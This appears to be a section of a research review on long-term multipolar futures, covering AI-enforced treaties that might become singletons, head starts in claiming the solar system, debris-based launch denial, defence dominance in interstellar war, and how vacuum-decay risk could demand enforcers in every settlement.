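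Rules enforced by the chips themselves might be less stable than a treaty that relies on inspection alone. Under inspection alone, a state can abandon its own restraints as soon as it discovers a violation by the other side. If the rules are built into the hardware, a state that has learned to disable them can race ahead while its rival's chips remain restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore tentatively prefer inspection, except when a few hours of unrestricted computing could be decisive, because discovering a violation would then come too late.

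### When the enforcer becomes a singleton

An enforcer strong enough to stop any party from leaving a treaty might itself be the highest power in the world. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* distinguishes an arbitrator that only checks whether promises are sincere from one that punishes those who break them. It mostly leaves the second kind aside because a world with one would no longer be meaningfully multipolar. A commenter asked whether creating even the first kind amounted to creating a singleton.

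An arbitrator without weapons wouldn't at first be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it couldn't stop the parties from ignoring it. The post suggests, however, that it would have to be far more capable than the systems it judged and keep growing as they grew, using resources they supplied. It could then end up able to overrule them. It might also become unnecessary once the parties had made all the agreements worth making, although they would then need a way to dismantle it.

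In MacAskill's version, the treaty needs no separate enforcer with its own army, because each country's AI systems refuse to break it. If the treaty bans only invasion and a few weapons, both governments still decide almost everything else, and neither can give orders to the other. If it also covers research, trade, taxes and future amendments, it controls the main features of the world as completely as a government would. Both governments might still exist, but the AIs that interpreted the treaty would make the final decisions in both countries.

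If a party willing to accept the consequences could still leave the treaty, several independent powers remain and the treaty can fail. A treaty that no party could leave is a singleton in at least the areas it covers, so a truly permanent settlement is hard to distinguish from a very limited world government.

### Who is left out

Spain and Portugal divided the world without consulting its inhabitants or the other European powers. France and England later founded colonies on the Spanish side of the line. An AI-enforced treaty would have to deal more firmly with outsiders, because they could outgrow the signatories. Suppose the signatories start with 90% of world output, but inspections slow their growth so that their output doubles every 18 months, while the outsiders' output doubles every year. The outsiders would catch up in less than ten years.

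*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed treaty against building superintelligence, would allow only members to own or operate the kinds of AI chips that need international supervision. Members would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop dangerous AI development elsewhere. According to the commentary on *Article V*, gathering chips into declared sites would also make them easier to destroy if a member kept violating the treaty.

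Such terms pressure smaller states to join but give them little say afterwards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the smaller states could share one signature on changes to the rules. That would protect them as a group, though not from one another, and the states that make chips or have large arsenals would still do most of the bargaining.

Citizens of the signatory states could lose as well. Rulers have often helped one another suppress revolts, as when Russia sent an army in 1849 to crush a revolution in Hungary on behalf of the Austrian emperor. An AI-enforced treaty that guaranteed the survival of each government could make those governments impossible to overthrow, while one that guaranteed only borders would leave people free to change their rulers.

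People born after a treaty is signed would live under terms they had no part in choosing. So would the AIs enforcing the treaty, if they have interests of their own. Finnveden and colleagues warn that constantly testing such systems and resetting them to earlier versions could harm them greatly, if they can be harmed.

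## How expansion into space would change the balance

A treaty that divided up the whole Earth would still leave out nearly all the resources within reach. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on the Earth. A power that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have about 20 million times as much energy as humanity uses today. Whoever claims most of the Sun's energy will have a larger economy than all those on Earth combined.

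### Claiming the solar system

Davidson, in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, describes two ways that powers could claim the solar system. In the first, each power takes a share that matches its present strength, so a power with 60% of world output gets about 60%. This makes no power more dominant than before, but it can make a temporary lead permanent. If a country claims 90% of the solar system while better technology gives it 90% of world output, rivals that later match its technology still can't match its resources.

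In the second, early arrivals crowd out everyone else, and the power that starts with 60% ends up with more than 90%. Davidson leaves open which is more likely.

Whether a balance would last depends largely on how one power's head start compares with the time that industry in space takes to double. Jordan Stone's forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a hypothetical power that mines asteroids, turns the material into solar collectors, and uses their energy to mine more. The eventual result is a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of collectors orbiting the Sun. In Stone's model, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five, doubling roughly every eight months. If the first power began with $500 million of equipment, a rival that started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

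The table applies that doubling time to two powers with 60% and 40% of world output. Each invests in proportion to its output, and both grow at the same rate until they have claimed everything.

| Head start | Stronger power's final share if it starts first | Weaker power's final share if it starts first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| 8 months | 75% | 57% |
| 2 years | 92% | 84% |
| 4 years | 99% | 98% |

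Rival powers could claim shares of space in proportion to their strength only if they started expanding at nearly the same time. With a two-year lead, even a weaker power could take most of the solar system.

Stone thinks a power might get such a lead by hiding its project. It could disguise the work as ordinary asteroid mining, build on the far side of the Sun, or turn its thin collectors edge-on to the Earth. But Stone is only about 20% confident that anyone could hide it, and then only for a short time. One commenter pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that developing it quickly would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to keep secret. Another argued that any power able to build self-replicating industry would start at once, because waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century.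 Davidson suggested in the same discussion that growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone went to space.

Sharing the Sun may also be difficult even if the powers start expanding at the same time. One power can shade its rival's collectors by putting its own closer to the Sun. The rival can then move closer still, and this can continue until the collectors overheat or melt. Current law offers little protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim celestial bodies, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they mine there, and Stone argues that every step towards a Dyson swarm is currently legal.

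The other powers would have good reason to intervene before a leader got far ahead. Davidson notes that the leader might calm them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, in which case they might let it take nearly everything.

### Blocking rivals' launches

A leader could also try to stop others from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse, examines whether one power could send self-sufficient robotic craft into space and then fill low orbit with debris.

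Even a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions in orbit would probably leave space open. If *E* is the expected number of fatal collisions during a rocket's ascent, the rocket's chance of getting through is e<sup>−E</sup>. Today *E* is about one in two million, because a rocket crosses the crowded region in minutes, while satellites spend years there. On pessimistic assumptions, Moorhouse estimates that a severe chain reaction would raise *E* to 0.25, so 78% of launches would still succeed.

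Deliberate debris could block launches much more effectively. If *E* were 10, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of a single success. Moorhouse estimates that reaching this value would require 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized particles, but that figure contains a mistake in converting kilograms to tonnes. The essay's formula gives about 59,000 tonnes, some 30 times the payload that all countries launched in 2024. Launching that much would cost about $59 billion at $1,000 a kilogram.

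Shielding is the best countermeasure. A thin outer sheet breaks a fast particle into a cloud of fragments, which a second wall can absorb. If shields stopped 99 out of 100 otherwise fatal collisions, *E* would fall from 10 to 0.1 and about 90% of rockets would get through. The blockading power would also have to keep replacing the particles, because they would drift down into the atmosphere. Its launch sites would be easy to find and bomb, and it would destroy its own satellites along with everyone else's.

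In the discussion under *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse concluded that debris matters much less than it had first seemed, but that other ways of blocking launches might work better. One obvious candidate is shooting rockets down as they climb, which a power that already had lasers or missiles in orbit could do without blocking its own launches.

### War between galaxies

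Claims in space matter in the long run only if their owners can keep them. Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (November 2025) examines whether they could, using the extreme case of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy contains one civilisation that can use most of that galaxy's energy, and the two civilisations are equally advanced. Millidge assumes that nothing travels faster than light, and concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender.

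Lasers would be the most frightening weapon because the beam arrives without warning. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes just as long to get there, so the attacker's information will be 5 million years old when the beam arrives. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre a second just after the attacker's last view of it could be anywhere within 17 light years of its predicted position. A laser that hit a thousand different spots a second, each 300 kilometres in radius, would need nearly nine trillion years to cover that area once.

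A cautious defender would therefore avoid building around stars. Millidge suggests drawing hydrogen out of them and spreading it among billions of habitats that keep changing course. Such a civilisation would use energy less efficiently, and messages between its parts would take longer, but it would offer few targets worth hitting.

Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach, but a defender that notices the launch has time to prepare. An object launched at 90% of the speed of light from 2.5 million light-years away arrives about 278,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender only needs to push the projectile slightly off course, rather than destroy it, and blind its sensors so that it can't steer back.

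Invasion ships have the hardest task because they have to stop. To brake from 90% of light speed using a rocket with an exhaust speed of a tenth of light speed, roughly the best that nuclear fusion could offer, a ship would need about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived. Its exhaust would point at the defenders while it braked, possibly for thousands of years. The survivors would face a galaxy's industry with only what they had carried.

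### Checking the physics

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts Millidge's conclusion but disputes much of the reasoning. Its most important objection is that laser beams spread. The radius of the spot is

r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the array that produces the beam. Millidge imagines arrays thousands of kilometres across. At a wavelength of one micrometre, an array 1,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot 29 million kilometres in radius by the time the beam reached the other galaxy. Narrowing that to 300 kilometres would take an array about 96 million kilometres wide, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

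The critique is therefore right that Millidge's arrays are far too small, but its figure for the width needed is at least a thousand times too large. A civilisation that could surround stars with collectors could probably build an array of the correct size. Lasers would have to cover almost all of the array's area, because if they covered only 1%, only about 1% of the light would reach the central spot.

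Lasers spread across a galaxy wouldn't need to coordinate during a battle. An array around one star is wide enough to focus the beam, and many such arrays could follow a firing schedule agreed long before. The critique also objects that such coordination would be impossible because a signal takes tens of thousands of years to cross a galaxy, but a schedule agreed in advance avoids this problem. The objection to another of Millidge's ideas, sheltering behind a black hole, is stronger, because the black hole's gravity would bend passing light towards the defenders.

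Launching a million-tonne projectile at 90% of light speed would take the attacker about a million times as much energy as the defender would need to deflect it. The critique puts the deflection energy at around 10<sup>20</sup> joules and presents this as a problem for the defender. The defender's more serious problem is that the projectile follows closely behind its own light. If the first light the defender sees left the projectile one light-hour away, the projectile arrives less than seven minutes after that light, whereas the critique allows over an hour. With only a tenth of the time, the defender would have to push at least ten times harder or place its sensors at least ten times further out. Pushing harder would still take much less energy than the launch did.

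None of these corrections overturns Millidge's result, and weaker lasers help the defender. The assumption that the two sides are equal matters more. Millidge acknowledges that a young civilisation still clustered around its stars could lose nearly everything in a first strike. An attacker with a thousand galaxies could also waste most of its effort and still win.

### Neighbouring stars and the solar system

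Most of the defender's advantage comes from distance, so it shrinks quickly as the powers get closer together. The table uses the same laser wavelength, 300-kilometre spot and projectile speed throughout.

| Distance | Age of the information used to aim | How far a change of 1 km/s moves the target | Width of laser array needed | Warning of a projectile, if the defender sees the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
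| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 17 light years | 96 million km | 278,000 years |
| 4 light years | 8 years | 250 million km | 150 km | 5 months |
| Earth to Sun | 17 minutes | 1,000 km | 60 cm | 55 seconds |

Millidge thinks defence would keep a small advantage between neighbouring stars. Stone is more confident, and guesses that a star system with a Dyson swarm could hold off an equal attacker using a fifth of the resources the attacker uses, or perhaps only a twentieth. The defender can see the results of each strike and rebuild with nearby material. An attacker 100 light years away has to wait a century after its weapons arrive to learn what they destroyed. It must also occupy the system afterwards, or the defender's surviving ships could return and rebuild.

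These ratios are guesses, and Stone applies them only to systems that have had time to prepare. A new settlement would have no debris screen and few spare collectors, so a second expedition a few years behind the first might well defeat it. Stone expects a settlement to stay this vulnerable for about 20 years.

Inside the solar system, delays are too short to protect anyone. Powers would have to rely on armour, numbers, decoys and the threat of retaliation, as they do on Earth. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that the common belief that attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit is mistaken, and that it leads states to arm against one another and overlook ways to reassure their rivals. Even if Townsend is right, defenders in orbit would have much less protection than Millidge finds between galaxies.

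The powers would thus compete for the Sun's energy where defence is weakest, and a balance would have to last through that contest before interstellar distances could help preserve it. Stone argues that a weaker rival couldn't escape by heading straight for another star, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could interfere with the rival's launch or overtake it with faster ships.

### How the first allocation could last

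In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to hold than to seize, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Owners might sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Such a defensive advantage is one of the few mechanisms that might bring the yearly risk of conquest close enough to zero for a balance to last millions of years.

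The rule for first dividing up space would matter a great deal. If settlers keep whatever they reach, the powers that are strongest when settlement begins will stay strongest. An auction would favour whoever was richest then. Powers could agree on a fairer procedure, but if they chose it badly they would be stuck with the results. They might not have long to decide. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun puts out in a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to all the galaxies within reach. Each craft would carry an AI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival.

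Defence-dominance preserves whatever division of the stars exists when settlement ends. If three powers take 40%, 35% and 25% of the stars, all three are probably safe. If one takes 90%, it has nine times as many as the rest combined. That would be enough to overwhelm them if capturing a system took five times the resources needed to hold it, but not if it took twenty times. If one power takes everything, distance protects it from outside challengers.

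Distance would protect rebels too. A government can't quickly put down a revolt 1,000 light years away, and if the rebels have an established star system, an attack may use more resources than the government would gain by retaking it. An empire that began with one owner might therefore break up into thousands of independent powers, unless it settled every star system with AIs that kept the same goals. Such a breakup would turn a unipolar beginning into a multipolar outcome, the reverse of what MacAskill's argument might suggest.

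### Whether so many powers could survive one another

A weapon that no one could defend against would undo all of this. Stone argues that settling the galaxy without common rule would probably be suicidal, because a single reckless settlement could destroy all the others. If people settled a billion star systems and one in a million would ever try this, about a thousand systems would.

Spreading out makes civilisation safer at first, but can make it less safe as settlements multiply. Suppose that each century, every settlement has a 5% chance of being wiped out by a local disaster and a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose also that survivors resettle whatever is lost. With one settlement, the chance of losing everything is 5% per century. With seven, it is less than one in 100 million, about as low as it can go. With a billion, it is 63%, nearly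 all of it from catastrophes that one settlement starts.

The argument depends first on whether such a catastrophe is possible. The leading candidate is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and if so, it could drop to a lower one. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* describes how a bubble would then expand at almost the speed of light, and matter as we know it could not exist inside. Physicists think this is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

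*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) surveyed physicists separately on whether our vacuum could decay and whether the decay could be caused deliberately. A forum essay, *Destroying the universe*, gives a 90% chance that our vacuum could decay but only about a 25% chance that even a galactic civilisation could trigger it. The 25% combines a 10% chance of doing it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16% chance of doing it through unknown effects of quantum gravity. These numbers are one person's judgement about physics that nobody has worked out.

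Stone's other candidates for galaxy-wide risks are mostly weaker. Self-replicating machines armed with lasers would threaten a whole galaxy only if its star systems couldn't fight them off, and the case for defence-dominance implies that they could. Time travel and faster-than-light ships may be impossible. Stone is about 60% sure that galaxy-wide risks are real and would eventually come about if settlement were uncoordinated, largely because there may be dangers no one has thought of yet. Stone says opinion among effective altruists is closer to 25%.

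The balance would also depend on how much energy it takes to trigger a catastrophe. If the energy of one star were enough, a billion settlements might each be able to do it. If it took the energy of a million stars, only the largest powers could, and they might guard against it by limiting how many stars anyone could combine.

The settlements would also probably not pose independent risks. If AI systems with the same goals ran all billion settlements, probably either nearly all would be willing to start a catastrophe or nearly all would refuse. If their shared design had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, the overall risk would stay at about one in a million however many settlements there were. The danger is much greater if settlements develop different values over millions of years, as independent powers probably would. A billion such settlements would have an even chance of surviving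 for a billion years only if each one's yearly risk of starting a catastrophe were below one in a billion billion.

If the danger is real, common rule would help only if it were almost perfect. Suppose a thousand settlements would each start a catastrophe unless stopped. If common rule stopped each with 99.9% reliability, one would still succeed on average, and there would be only a 37% chance that none did. For a 99% chance of survival, it could fail no more than once in 100,000 attempts. No one would be left to punish an attempt that succeeded, and a distant authority would hear of an attempt too late to stop it. Every settlement would therefore need its own enforcers from the beginning, perhaps AI systems bound by a treaty like those that rivals might use on Earth.

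Such a rule needn't end the powers' independence, since it could ban a short list of experiments and leave each power to run everything else. But the enforcers would have to inspect any laboratory that might break the ban, and be strong enough to shut it down. That would give them an armed presence in every star system, which a government could use to rule the galaxy. A settler who thought vacuum decay was probably impossible and galactic tyranny quite likely could reasonably prefer to go without the rule and risk vacuum decay.

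The powers would also have to agree on the ban before their fastest ships departed. Later ships could overtake a slow early expedition and enforce the ban on it, but they could never catch one travelling at nearly the speed of light.
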